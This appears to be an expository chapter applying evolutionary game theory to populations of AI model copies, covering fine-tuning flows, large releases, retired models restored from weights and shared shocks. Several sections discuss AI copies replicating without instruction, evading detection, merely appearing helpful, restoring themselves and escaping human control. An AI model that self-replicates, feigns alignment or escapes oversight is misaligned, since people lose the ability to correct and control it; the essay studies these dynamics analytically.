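Let n_i be the number of running copies of type i. New copies of type i start at rate b_i per existing copy, and operators retire copies at rate d_i, so net copying is g_i = b_i − d_i. Fine-tuning turns copies of type i into type j at rate ρ_ij, the symbol for switching rates in a revision protocol. The number of copies then changes at the rate

dn_i/dt = g_i·n_i + Σ_j n_j·ρ_ji − n_i·Σ_j ρ_ij.

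Fine-tuning changes what agents do but not how many there are, so the whole population grows at the average rate of net copying, ḡ = x_1·g_1 + ... + x_n·g_n. The shares therefore follow

dx_i/dt = x_i·(g_i − ḡ) + Σ_j x_j·ρ_ji − x_i·Σ_j ρ_ij.

The term with g_i represents copying minus retirement, relative to the average. The other two terms represent the flows into and out of type i through fine-tuning.

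For example, suppose a company runs 600 copies of type 1 and 400 of type 2. Net copying is −5% a month for type 1 and +15% for type 2, and fine-tuning turns type 1 into type 2 at a rate of 10% a month. Average net copying is 3%, which is 8 percentage points above the figure for type 1. The share of type 1 therefore falls at a rate of 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 a month through copying and retirement and 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 a month through fine-tuning, or 0.108 a month in total.

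Without fine-tuning, and with net copying equal to payoff, the equation becomes the replicator equation. If net copying is the same for every type, the term with g_i vanishes and leaves a mean dynamic. This is also the replicator equation if fine-tuning follows proportional imitation, as it was for people who imitate. If net copying equals payoff and fine-tuning follows proportional imitation, the population follows the same path as under either process alone, but twice as fast.

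The theory does not require biological birth, so the folk theorem and the results on evolutionarily stable strategies also hold for software agents if copying or fine-tuning responds to payoffs in the right way.

The two processes can also work against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator, suppose that net copying equals payoff while a developer fine-tunes defectors into cooperators at rate m. The share x of cooperators then follows

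dx/dt = (1 − x)(m − x).

If m is 0.3, the population settles at 30% cooperators, although cooperators still earn less than defectors. If m is 1 or more, cooperators take over. Anyone who observed only the stable shares might wrongly conclude that the two types earn the same.

### Who sets the growth rates

Developers and buyers decide how many copies of a commercial model run. They may consider price, test scores or legal risk, and an agent's payoffs from encounters with other agents matter only if they affect those decisions. The general replicator equation still holds, but the special case that uses game payoffs as growth rates is then the wrong one to use.

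*Evolvable AI* (April 2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, describes two scenarios that differ in who or what sets growth. In the "breeder" scenario, people choose the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. In the equation, breeders choose b_i and d_i directly, while in an ecosystem these rates depend on how well a type gets itself copied and avoids removal.

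Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a contained example of an ecosystem. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, is harder to classify. Müller and colleagues count it among the techniques that bring AI closer to an ecosystem. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees, because people choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He is right about this system on the narrow question of who sets the agents' growth rates.

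Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in a July 2026 commentary condensed from an earlier essay. They mainly disagree about models with published weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone who has them run the model. Müller and colleagues argue that users, hobbyists and competitors influence which variants of these models spread, so the situation looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that it is still breeding when many people with different tastes do the selecting. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from many separate decisions, and dogs developed into many types instead of converging on one aggressive type.

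Boudry's comparison is a good reason not to treat every market as blind selection. It does not mean that the selected traits will be harmless, and he does not claim that it does. Müller and colleagues note that platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that people would then be responsible for the harm, because they chose those traits. Responsibility matters for deciding whom to regulate, but the shares can be forecast from the growth rates alone, regardless of whose purposes shape them.

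Breeders can also select for traits they do not want. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose that demand from buyers gives defectors a copying advantage of 1, and that a developer retires the defectors it detects at rate 3. Ordinary defectors then decline relative to cooperators at rate 2. But if the developer detects some variant only a fifth as often, it retires that variant at rate 0.6, and the variant gains on cooperators at rate 0.4. If such a variant arises, inspection therefore selects for defectors that are harder to detect.

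Müller and colleagues argue that an ecosystem could be near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These experiments show that copying can occur without a human deciding on it, but a type spreads this way only if its copies multiply faster than people find and stop them. If each copy starts an average of 0.5 new copies a day, the number of copies shrinks when people stop them at a rate of 0.6 per copy per day and grows when that rate is 0.4.

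Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will find the distinction hard to use without measurable thresholds. The point at which unauthorised copying outpaces removal would be one such threshold, although either rate would be difficult to measure outside a laboratory.

### Releases that exceed the invasion barrier

Stability analysis usually assumes that a new type starts out rare, but a software company can replace much of a population in a day. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, stag hunters resist invasion as long as the share of hare hunters stays below the invasion barrier of 1/4. If a developer replaces 30% of the stag hunters with hare hunters at once, the remaining stag hunters average 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, while hare hunters earn 3. Under the replicator equation, the share of stag hunters then falls to 10% after 3.0 units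 of time and to 1% after 3.8. If the developer replaces only 20%, stag hunters recover to 99% after about 5.0 units.

Spreading out the release can prevent the collapse. If the developer replaces 15% of the population twice, stag hunters recover as long as the second release comes at least 0.93 units after the first. This works only if unsuccessful copies disappear between releases. If customer contracts keep every copy running for a year, the two releases add up to 30% and cross the barrier.

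A large release can also help a strategy spread. Rare stag hunters cannot invade a population of hare hunters, but if a developer converts more than three quarters of that population at once, stag hunting will spread to the rest. An equilibrium that is stable against every rare mutant may therefore not survive a change made by a company that controls most of the copies.

Actual replacements vary widely in size. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5, launched in August 2025, as the new default for all logged-in ChatGPT users. GPT-4o had been the default for most users until then (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*), so most users changed models within a short time. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026), so its later retirement replaced very few copies.

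Such a replacement can happen without users doing anything. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations move to newer models by default, and that custom versions of ChatGPT move automatically to the closest equivalent. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) have to choose a replacement themselves, but they may well choose the same one. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a dozen models scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the substitute for seven of them.

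None of these replacements is known to have pushed a population across an invasion barrier. Whether a replacement does so also depends on the payoffs when old and new models interact, and on how often they interact.

Retirement can also remove many types at once. OpenAI keeps a customer's fine-tuned model running only until it retires the base model underneath. Every strategy built on that base then disappears on the same day, however well it was doing, so in the equation d_i jumps for the whole lineage. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs there, which removes one way for customers to turn one type into another.

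### Updates that come in batches

In a mean dynamic, agents reconsider their strategies at different times, so each can respond to changes the others have already made. If a developer updates many agents together, they all respond to the same state.

Take Hawk–Dove with a prize of 2 and an injury of 4, where Hawk is the best response below one half Hawks and Dove above it. In each round, a randomly chosen fraction s of the population switches to the current best response, or keeps it if it already uses it. If x is the share of Hawks, the next share is

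(1 − s)·x + s if x is below 1/2, and (1 − s)·x if x is above 1/2.

With s = 0.5 and 10% Hawks at the start, the share goes to 55%, 27.5%, 63.8%, 31.9% and so on. It never settles at one half. To find where it ends up, call the lower share L and the upper one U. Each must lead to the other, so U = (1 − s)·L + s and L = (1 − s)·U. The solution is

L = (1 − s)/(2 − s) and U = 1/(2 − s).

Every starting share leads to this alternation except exactly one half, where the two strategies tie.

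| Fraction updated each round | Hawks alternate between | Average payoff over two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% and 50.3% | 0.500 |
| 10% | 47.4% and 52.6% | 0.499 |
| 50% | 33.3% and 66.7% | 0.444 |
| 100% | 0% and 100% | 0 |

With s = 0.5, each update installs the strategy that was earning more, but the resulting change in shares makes that strategy earn less. At one third Hawks, a Hawk earns 1 and a Dove earns 0.67. The update raises the share of Hawks to two thirds, where a Hawk earns 0 and a Dove earns 0.33. The long-run average share of Hawks is one half for every value of s, so an average over many rounds would look like equilibrium even if the whole population switched back and forth.

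The swings occur because agents update in large batches and their response is all-or-nothing. Suppose instead that every agent uses proportional imitation each round, copying with a probability equal to the payoff gap. Near one half, the gap is small and few agents switch, so the distance from equilibrium roughly halves each round. A developer can avoid the swings by updating fewer agents at a time, or by making the number of updates depend on how much there is to gain.

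### Decisions based on old data

Even if agents change one at a time, they may respond to outdated payoffs. A developer who fine-tunes a model on last spring's records teaches it what worked then, when the population may have been different.

Alboszta and Miękisz (2004), in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, compared two kinds of delay in games with two strategies and a mixed ESS. They found that only one of them can make the equilibrium unstable.

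In their model of delayed imitation, agents meet and copy each other now, but the payoffs they compare are τ units of time old. For the Hawk–Dove game above, the continuous version is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·[1 − 2x(t − τ)],

where x(t − τ) is the share of Hawks at the time of the old data. Suppose that Hawks have just passed one half. The data still come from a time when they were scarce and successful, so their share keeps rising. By the time the data record that Hawks are too common, the population has overshot, and the same thing happens on the way down.

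Whether these swings die out depends on the length of the delay. Alboszta and Miękisz credit Tao and Wang with the exact limit for the continuous version, published in 1997. Let δ_1 be Dove's advantage over Hawk against a Hawk, and δ_2 Hawk's advantage over Dove against a Dove. The mixed ESS is asymptotically stable if

τ < π·(δ_1 + δ_2)/(2·δ_1·δ_2),

and unstable if the delay is longer. Here both advantages are 1, so the limit is π, or about 3.14 units of time. Without a delay, a small disturbance shrinks by a factor of e every 2 units. If a unit is a month, a population that would recover at this pace with fresh data can tolerate data up to about three months old. At the limit, each full swing takes four times the delay, or about a year.

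Multiplying all the payoffs by ten reduces the delay limit to 0.31 units, because a population that reacts faster needs more recent data. Larger payoffs can therefore make a stable mixture unstable, whereas without a delay they only speed up the approach to equilibrium.

In the delayed-birth model, new individuals enter the population τ time units after their parents earned the payoffs that produced them. The number of newcomers of each type therefore depends on that type's payoff and number of individuals τ time units earlier. Alboszta and Miękisz proved that the ESS is asymptotically stable in this model for any delay.

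The proof depends on the mix of types among the newcomers. Adding 1 to every Hawk–Dove payoff ensures that none is negative, as the model requires. In a population with 80% Hawks, a Hawk then produces offspring at rate 0.6 and a Dove at rate 1.2. Hawks contribute 0.48 of the total rate of 0.72, so two thirds of the newcomers are Hawks, which is between the parents' 80% and the equilibrium of 50%. The share of Hawks among newcomers is never on the opposite side of the equilibrium from the share among their parents, so however late the newcomers arrive, they cannot make the population overshoot by ever larger amounts.

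In delayed imitation, by contrast, the current number of each type changes at a rate set by past payoffs. If Hawks were scarce and doing well three months ago and are common now, the large current number of Hawks still grows at the rate set when they were scarce. This better describes a developer who uses old records to decide which running agents to fine-tune. A company that orders computers for its successful models in proportion to their current numbers, and starts the new copies half a year later, is closer to delayed birth. Starting a copy of a finished model takes little time, so for software the delay is more likely to lie in the information, which is the kind of delay that can destabilise a population.

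Delays can have other effects when they differ between types. *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (2024) studies populations whose young become players at a rate that depends on their strategy. In a growing population, a type that waits longer grows more slowly even if its payoff is the same. Suppose each copy produces new copies at rate 2 and operators retire copies at rate 1. The type grows at rate 1 if new copies start at once, but at only about 0.37 if they start one time unit later, because each group of new copies then comes from an earlier, smaller population. The wait makes no such difference if the total number stays constant. An equation for the shares alone is therefore not enough when delays differ, because the population's size also matters.

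*Evolutionary dynamics of the delayed replicator-mutator equation* (2021) combines both kinds of delay with steady flows between types and finds that populations can settle into a lasting cycle. Developers who keep fine-tuning agents from one type into another create such flows, so they cannot rely on the results for pure copying.

### Retired models that return

Under the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, and extinction in an animal population is normally final. Retiring a model stops its running copies but doesn't necessarily destroy its weights, so whoever holds the weights can start new copies later.

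OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users complained. In a post that Willison reproduced on 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Five days later, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that the model was back. OpenAI later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

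A minority of users with strong preferences brought the model back, which a payoff averaged over all users would not have predicted. OpenAI later cited the model's 0.1% usage as a reason for retiring it, but that figure is an imperfect measure of its appeal. Altman had offered the model only to Plus subscribers, so low usage partly reflected limited access.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, although business and education customers could still use it in custom versions until 3 April. Some versions remained available through the API. In October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 described a continuing campaign to save the model (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights but keep the training data and methods private. Anyone with enough computing power could then restart GPT-4o, so OpenAI could no longer retire it everywhere.

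In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It has not promised to publish them. One stated purpose is to be able to make past models available again, which Anthropic's documentation says the company hopes to do at some point. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but is keeping it available to the public. So officially retiring a model does not necessarily reduce the number of running copies to zero.

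We can include restored models by adding a flow of restarted copies to the equation for n_i. Even a few restarts allow a type to return from zero, but they do not always bring back the earlier state. In the earlier example, a developer replaced 30% of a stag-hunting population with hare hunters. After 1.2 units of time, 60% of the population still hunt stag, and the developer can reverse the decline by switching just over 15% of the population back. After 3.8 units, only 1% hunt stag, and the developer would have to switch more than 74% of the population back.

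Quick reversals therefore have an advantage beyond limiting immediate harm. OpenAI has made several. On 29 April 2025 it announced that it had reverted an update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable. In June it withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content.

A resident model is secure only if it also resists every stored predecessor that somebody might restart. In Rock–Scissors–Paper with losses that outweigh wins, for example, a finite population that has lost Scissors ends up all Paper. But if somebody has kept the Scissors model's weights, a few restarted copies can invade Paper, and stored copies of Rock can then invade Scissors.

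## When all copies of a model face the same shock

In the standard equations, a type grows at its average payoff because each individual's luck is independent of the others'. Copies of a model that share weights or a data centre can fail together, and then their growth rate no longer equals their average payoff.

Shared luck matters because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) compares a type that always leaves 3 offspring with one that leaves either 2 or 4, with equal chances. Both average 3. If the whole second type has good and bad generations together, it multiplies by 2 × 4 = 8 over one good and one bad generation, while the first type multiplies by 9. If each individual's luck were independent, a large population of either type would multiply by 9 over two generations.

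When all copies of a type face the same shock, the type's long-run growth rate is therefore the expected logarithm of its growth factor, the number by which it multiplies in a generation. Taking logarithms turns the product of growth factors over many generations into a sum, and by the law of large numbers, the average of its terms approaches their expected value. Invasion fitness in a fluctuating environment is the same quantity.

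### Lineages that spread their bets

In Brennan and Lo's model, individuals live for one generation and choose between two actions. With probability p, the first action brings m offspring and the second none. Otherwise the second brings m and the first none. Everyone in a generation faces the same state. Individuals inherit a probability f of choosing the first action, but each makes its own choice, so in a large lineage a share f chooses it. The lineage multiplies by m·f in one state and by m·(1 − f) in the other, and its long-run growth rate is

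ln m + p·ln f + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f).

The slope of this expression, p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero at f = p. The fastest-growing lineage therefore mixes its actions in proportion to the odds that they succeed. With three offspring per success and p = 0.7:

| Share choosing the likelier action | Expected offspring | Log growth rate | Growth over ten generations, seven of them favouring the likelier action |
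|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.41 | 58-fold |
| 70% | 1.74 | 0.49 | 131-fold |
| 95% | 2.04 | 0.16 | 5-fold |
| 100% | 2.10 | −∞ | extinct |

If each copy's luck were independent, the lineages would rank as they do in the second column. After ten generations, the 95% lineage would be nearly five times as large as the 70% lineage, and a lineage that always chose the more likely action would do best.

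Even with shared luck, the 95% lineage has the larger expected size after ten generations, about 1,250 times its starting size against 254 times. But 80% of that expected size comes from the 2.8% of histories in which the likelier action succeeds all ten times. The 95% lineage is ahead in only 15% of histories, and this proportion tends to zero over time.

Unlike the mixture in Hawk–Dove, the mixture in this model does not depend on opponents. Each individual must also inherit the mixture itself. If 70% of a population always chose the first action and 30% always chose the second, one type would die out in the first generation and the other as soon as the state changed.

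Matching behaviour exactly to the odds is best only if the wrong action leaves no offspring. If it leaves one, the best share for the likelier action rises from 70% to 90%. If it leaves two, always choosing the likelier action is best, so diversification helps only when the wrong action leaves few enough offspring.

Brennan and Lo propose that their model explains probability matching. People who guess the tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time often guess heads about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always guessed heads. Experimenters have found similar behaviour in ants, fish and pigeons. In the model, shared risks favour this habit, but Brennan and Lo do not measure the risks that any of these species faced. Some experiments also found clear departures from matching, which the model allows for when failure is only partial.

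### Shocks in the replicator equation

Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris added shared shocks to the replicator equation in 1992. In their model, each type's growth rate fluctuates randomly around its payoff, and the fluctuation is the same for every member of the type. If the fluctuation has variance σ² per unit of time, the type's long-run growth rate is its average payoff minus σ²/2. Hofbauer and Imhof (2009) analyse the model's long-run behaviour in *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics*.

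The penalty can reverse the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma where defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators. Suppose shared shocks affect only defectors. If the variance of these shocks is above 2, the penalty lowers defectors' growth rate by more than 1, and cooperators take over even though defection is the better choice in every encounter.

This holds for populations that breed or make copies, but *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (2014) finds that noise affects a population differently when its members imitate one another. If two strategies have the same expected payoff, each survives with probability equal to its initial share, however much its payoff varies. A strategy that is better on average always has some chance of surviving, even with very noisy payoffs, whereas under Fudenberg and Harris's equation enough noise makes its extinction certain.

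For software, whether the variance penalty applies therefore depends on what the shock does. A failure that destroys running copies belongs in the copying term of the previous section's equation, and the penalty applies. The penalty need not apply if a bad month only changes which assistant people choose to imitate.

### Helping people as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the Brennan–Lo model to AI systems that depend on people to restart them after a failure. Its example of copies exposed to a common failure is the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran simultaneously on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour copies that help people, even if helping makes those copies multiply more slowly.

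One generation in the model is a cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to a year. In a normal cycle, a copy that uses all its resources to multiply leaves m successors. A copy that provides a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, gives up a fraction c of those successors. Lo and Zhao call the first kind of copy self-directed and the second aligned.

With probability p, a shock hits the whole lineage. Each copy then leaves only h_A successors through its own means, plus another h_H if people restore it. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, its long-run growth rate is

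p·ln[h_A + (1 − s)·h_H + f·(2s − 1)·h_H] + (1 − p)·ln[m·(1 − c·f)].

The first term covers shocks, in which aligned copies do better, and the second covers normal cycles, in which they do worse. The share that makes growth fastest is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)·[(1 − s) + h_A/h_H]/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The part p/c is the value of insurance, which is high when shocks are frequent and helping costs little. The rest is a deduction for protection that a copy gets without helping, either because people restore it by mistake or because it can restore itself.

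Suppose that a shock hits in 2% of cycles and that helping costs 10% of a copy's successors. The formula gives these aligned shares:

| Accuracy of targeting | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If copies cannot restore themselves at all, selection favours some helping only when targeting is more than 85.5% accurate. If targeting is perfect, helping disappears once self-restoration reaches about 20% of what people provide.

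Dependence on people does not favor helpful copies unless people direct their support to those copies. Suppose helpful copies make people richer, and people then restore every failed system more generously. Self-directed lineages gain just as much without spending resources on helping, so they still grow faster.

Selection can also remove the dependence on human help. With 95% accuracy and one successor per restored copy, spending a tenth of a lineage's resources on helping brings 0.9 extra successors per copy after a shock. If the same spending on private backups brings more than that, selection replaces helping entirely with backups. Growth alone can have a similar effect when people can restore only a fixed number of copies. If the number of copies doubles, each copy's share of human help halves, and self-restoration could rise from 10% to 20% of human capacity without any technical progress.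 That rise nearly eliminates helping in the first row of the table.

### Why people may stop targeting

People must make an effort to find out which systems helped them before they can favour those systems. Lo and Zhao assume that some people target accurately, which lowers their own growth rate, while others restore copies at random. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, targeting is a public good, and those who skip the effort do better. The share of people who target then falls to zero, and selection for helpful copies ends.

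Targeting can survive if those who do it get some extra benefit, but only once enough people take part. In the example with 2% shocks and a 10% cost, even people who target perfectly must make up more than 71% of the population before selection favours any helping. Below that level, the extra benefit is zero because there are no helpful copies to produce it. As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on the starting share.

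Even if some helping survives, it may not be enough to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned copies raise the population's growth rate, that self-directed copies lower it, and that both effects increase with the number of copies per person. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, and AI can outgrow the human population without human help, at least half of the copies must be aligned for people to survive in the long run. In the table's best case, 20% are aligned.

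If copies cannot restore themselves, however, they cannot drive the human population to zero in this model. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer systems, so each shock shrinks the AI population more and the human population recovers. When copies can restore themselves, the outcome may depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, 52% of runs took no more than ten human generations to reach the aligned share that people needed. Early shocks helped, because they held back the AI population while the human population was still growing.

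### After controls end

At present, people also decide which systems to deploy. Lo and Zhao represent this control as a penalty that reduces the number of successors of any copy that an evaluation classifies as self-directed. In their example, the evaluation is wrong 10% of the time, and helping reduces a copy's successors by 10%, merely appearing helpful by 15%, and escaping control by 20%. Helping is then the fastest-growing behaviour only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed copies grow fastest under a weaker penalty, while copies that only appear helpful grow fastest under a stronger one, because helpful copies lose too many successors when the evaluation misclassifies them.

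Once controls end, they no longer affect growth, and the aligned share moves toward whatever people's remaining restoration habits favour. If people restore at random and helping lowers growth by 5% per cycle, the ratio of a fully aligned lineage to a self-directed one falls by about 5% each cycle. After 50 cycles, roughly one human generation, the ratio is 0.95^50, or about 8%, of its starting value.

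If people continue to target their help, the decline can be much slower. In three simulated cases, the aligned share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after controls ended, but eventually fell to between 20% and 48%. The median time to get close to these final values ranged from 12 to 45 human generations. Good behaviour soon after controls end would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

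### Testing the insurance argument

Lo and Zhao's results follow from their assumptions, but several of these are doubtful for real AI systems. One assumption is that copies in a lineage share the same shocks but choose their actions independently. The shared weights that make copies fail together could also make them act alike. Lo and Zhao therefore analyse the opposite extreme, in which all copies of a lineage take the same action in each cycle. A lineage can then no longer hedge by mixing actions, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With 2% shocks and a 10% cost, full alignment wins only if targeting is more than 99.4% accurate, whereas 85.5% was enough for some alignment when copies chose independently. Real copies probably fall between the extremes, since the same model can behave differently for different users.

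Selection may also have little time to favour the insurance. With a 2% chance per cycle, a shock comes on average once in 50 cycles, or 12 to 50 years, and developers are unlikely to keep the same behaviour in a lineage for that long. Until a shock comes, the lineage with 20% aligned copies grows 2% more slowly per cycle than a fully self-directed rival. After 50 cycles without a shock, its size relative to that rival has fallen to 36% of what it was at the start.

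Stored weights weaken the argument further. In the model, one shock eliminates a lineage that cannot restore itself and that nobody else restores. In practice, a company can restart such a lineage from its stored weights. If it does so whether or not the lineage provided the costly service, this counts as untargeted restoration, which reduces the value of helping.

The assumption that helping is costly has the opposite effect. Many commercial models spread because people find them useful and pay for them. If people also reward helpful copies in normal cycles, and the expected extra reward covers the cost of helping, the model predicts full alignment without any shocks, so insurance matters only for help that customers don't already pay for. With 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal output is enough.

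The human side of the model is the least realistic. In it, people inherit their willingness to target, which spreads through differences in population growth over generations of 25 to 30 years. Real people can change their minds within days, and a regulator or an insurer can do the checking for everyone and share out the cost. Free riding could therefore destroy targeting much faster than in the model, or institutions could stop that from happening. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such institutions and assume the effects of AI on human population growth instead of deriving them from an economic model.

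No data exist to settle these questions. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that fits their definition of a shock, so even p is a guess. They drew 400,000 parameter combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that copies cannot restore themselves and that people give no rewards in normal cycles. Selection favoured enough helping for human survival in only 2.4% of these combinations. This share depends on the chosen ranges and is not a probability that people will survive. Making any one of four ranges more favourable raised the share to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7%. With the original ranges, adding a reward worth 20% of a copy's normal output raised the share to 36.4%.

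## Successors that are designed rather than randomly mutated (2026)

The theory of continuous traits assumes that mutations are rare, small and undirected. An AI system that helps build the next one can break all three assumptions at once. Every successor may differ from its predecessor, the difference may be large, and the designer may have chosen it to raise fitness. Three papers from 2026 model or test selection in such cases, and all three depart from the classical account of when selection raises a population's average fitness.

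### When average fitness rises

In 1930 R. A. Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the wording quoted by Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, fitness increases at a rate "equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that time". The replicator equation gives a simple version. If each type has a constant growth rate r_i, the average growth rate changes at the rate

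Σ_i r_i·dx_i/dt = Σ_i x_i·r_i·(r_i − r̄),

which is the variance of the growth rates. A variance is never negative, so the average never falls.

This fails when growth rates depend on the mix of types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, the variance in payoff is 1/4 when half the population cooperates. The shift toward defectors would by itself raise the average payoff at that rate, but it also lowers everyone's payoff at a rate of 1/2, so the average falls at a rate of 1/4. Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change, though not necessarily progress.

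George Price, co-author of the 1973 paper on animal conflict, found a more general equation that also covers imperfect copying. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in a few lines. Let parent i make up a share q_i of the population and have a trait value z_i, such as body size. Let w_i be its number of offspring relative to the average, and Δz_i the difference between its offspring's trait and its own. The average trait among offspring is the sum of q_i·w_i·(z_i + Δz_i). Subtracting the parents' average gives

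Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz).

The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term, called transmission, is the average difference between offspring and parents, and it is zero if all copies are exact.

The trait can also be fitness itself. Let W_i be the number of offspring that type i leaves, and suppose that it stays the same over time. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, writes the change in average fitness as

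ΔW̄ = Var(W)/W̄ + E(W·τ)/W̄,

where τ_i is how much fitter type i's offspring are than type i, averaged over exact copies and mutants. Without mutation, τ is zero and Fisher's result returns.

Suppose half of a population leaves 2 offspring each and the other half leaves 4. The average is 3 and the variance is 1, so selection raises the average by 1/3. If copying errors also make offspring 0.5 less fit than their parents, the average falls by 1/6 instead. If a designer makes them 0.5 fitter, it rises by 5/6. Rare or small mutations keep τ close to zero, so biologists can often treat selection as the main force, but τ may be the larger term when successors are designed.

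The Price equation doesn't predict how large τ will be. Van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing on its own, but values it as an exact definition of selection.

The transmission term also counts only parents that reproduce. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals that would pass on harmful changes but never have offspring. Similarly, an AI system that would design terrible successors has no effect on τ if nobody runs those successors.

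Iacovacci interprets the transmission term as the result of many natural experiments. A mutant shares its parent's other genes and environment, so the difference in fitness between the two measures the mutation's effect. This requires that mutations occur regardless of whether they help, and that one individual's fitness does not depend on the others. The second requirement excludes most of the games in this field. Designers violate the first. If they make a change only where they expect it to work, its average success does not measure the effect it would have on a randomly chosen system.

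### Programs on a branching tree

Even random mutation can keep a population away from the highest fitness. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, illustrates this with two fitness peaks, one tall and narrow, the other lower and broad. Suppose fitness depends on two traits, a type at the top of the narrow peak leaves 10 offspring, and a typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide. Harris's formula gives a long-run growth factor of only 3.8 per generation, because mutations move many offspring off the peak. If the broad peak is half as high but ten times as wide, its growth factor is 4.5, so the population on it outgrows the one on the narrow peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

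In Harris's model of AI, each program produces successors with fixed probabilities, which Harris treats as a mechanical property of the program that people cannot control. People do control the program's fitness, meaning how much computing power they give to its successors. A terabyte of memory could hold any of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion programs, so Harris assumes that design never leads back to an earlier program, whereas in DNA a later mutation can undo an earlier one. Under this assumption, all possible histories form a tree branching from a single root program.

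The number that decides a program's long-run success is its lineage exponent. If one copy of the program has Z(s) descendants after s generations, the exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows,

the average factor by which the whole lineage multiplies per generation. Its logarithm is a growth rate like invasion fitness, except that it covers everything the program's successors turn into.

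Suppose that program A and all its successors have a fitness of 2, while program B has a fitness of 3 but all its successors have 1.5. After one generation, B leads by 3 descendants to 2. After three, A leads by 8 to 6.75, and after ten by 1,024 to 115. The exponents are 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so A wins despite its lower fitness because it designs better successors.

A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. In one of Harris's examples, the root has a fitness of 1, and every program is equally likely to produce a better or a worse successor. The difference in fitness is 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The root's exponent is 2. A lineage that got worse at the first step can never rise above a fitness of 1, and any lineage that has ever got worse eventually loses its share of the population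 to those that have improved at every step.

Nothing so far guarantees that average fitness rises. Suppose that each program, starting with the root, can produce only one successor, and that fitness along this chain is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Every member of a given generation runs the same program, so the variance in fitness is zero and selection has no effect. The whole change comes from the transmission term, and fitness falls toward zero. Harris concedes that it seems odd for a capable system to design worse successors, but points out that a temporary decline could be a necessary step toward later success.

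### Keeping what already works

Harris proves that average fitness reaches its maximum if fitness has an upper limit and a condition called η-locking holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself.

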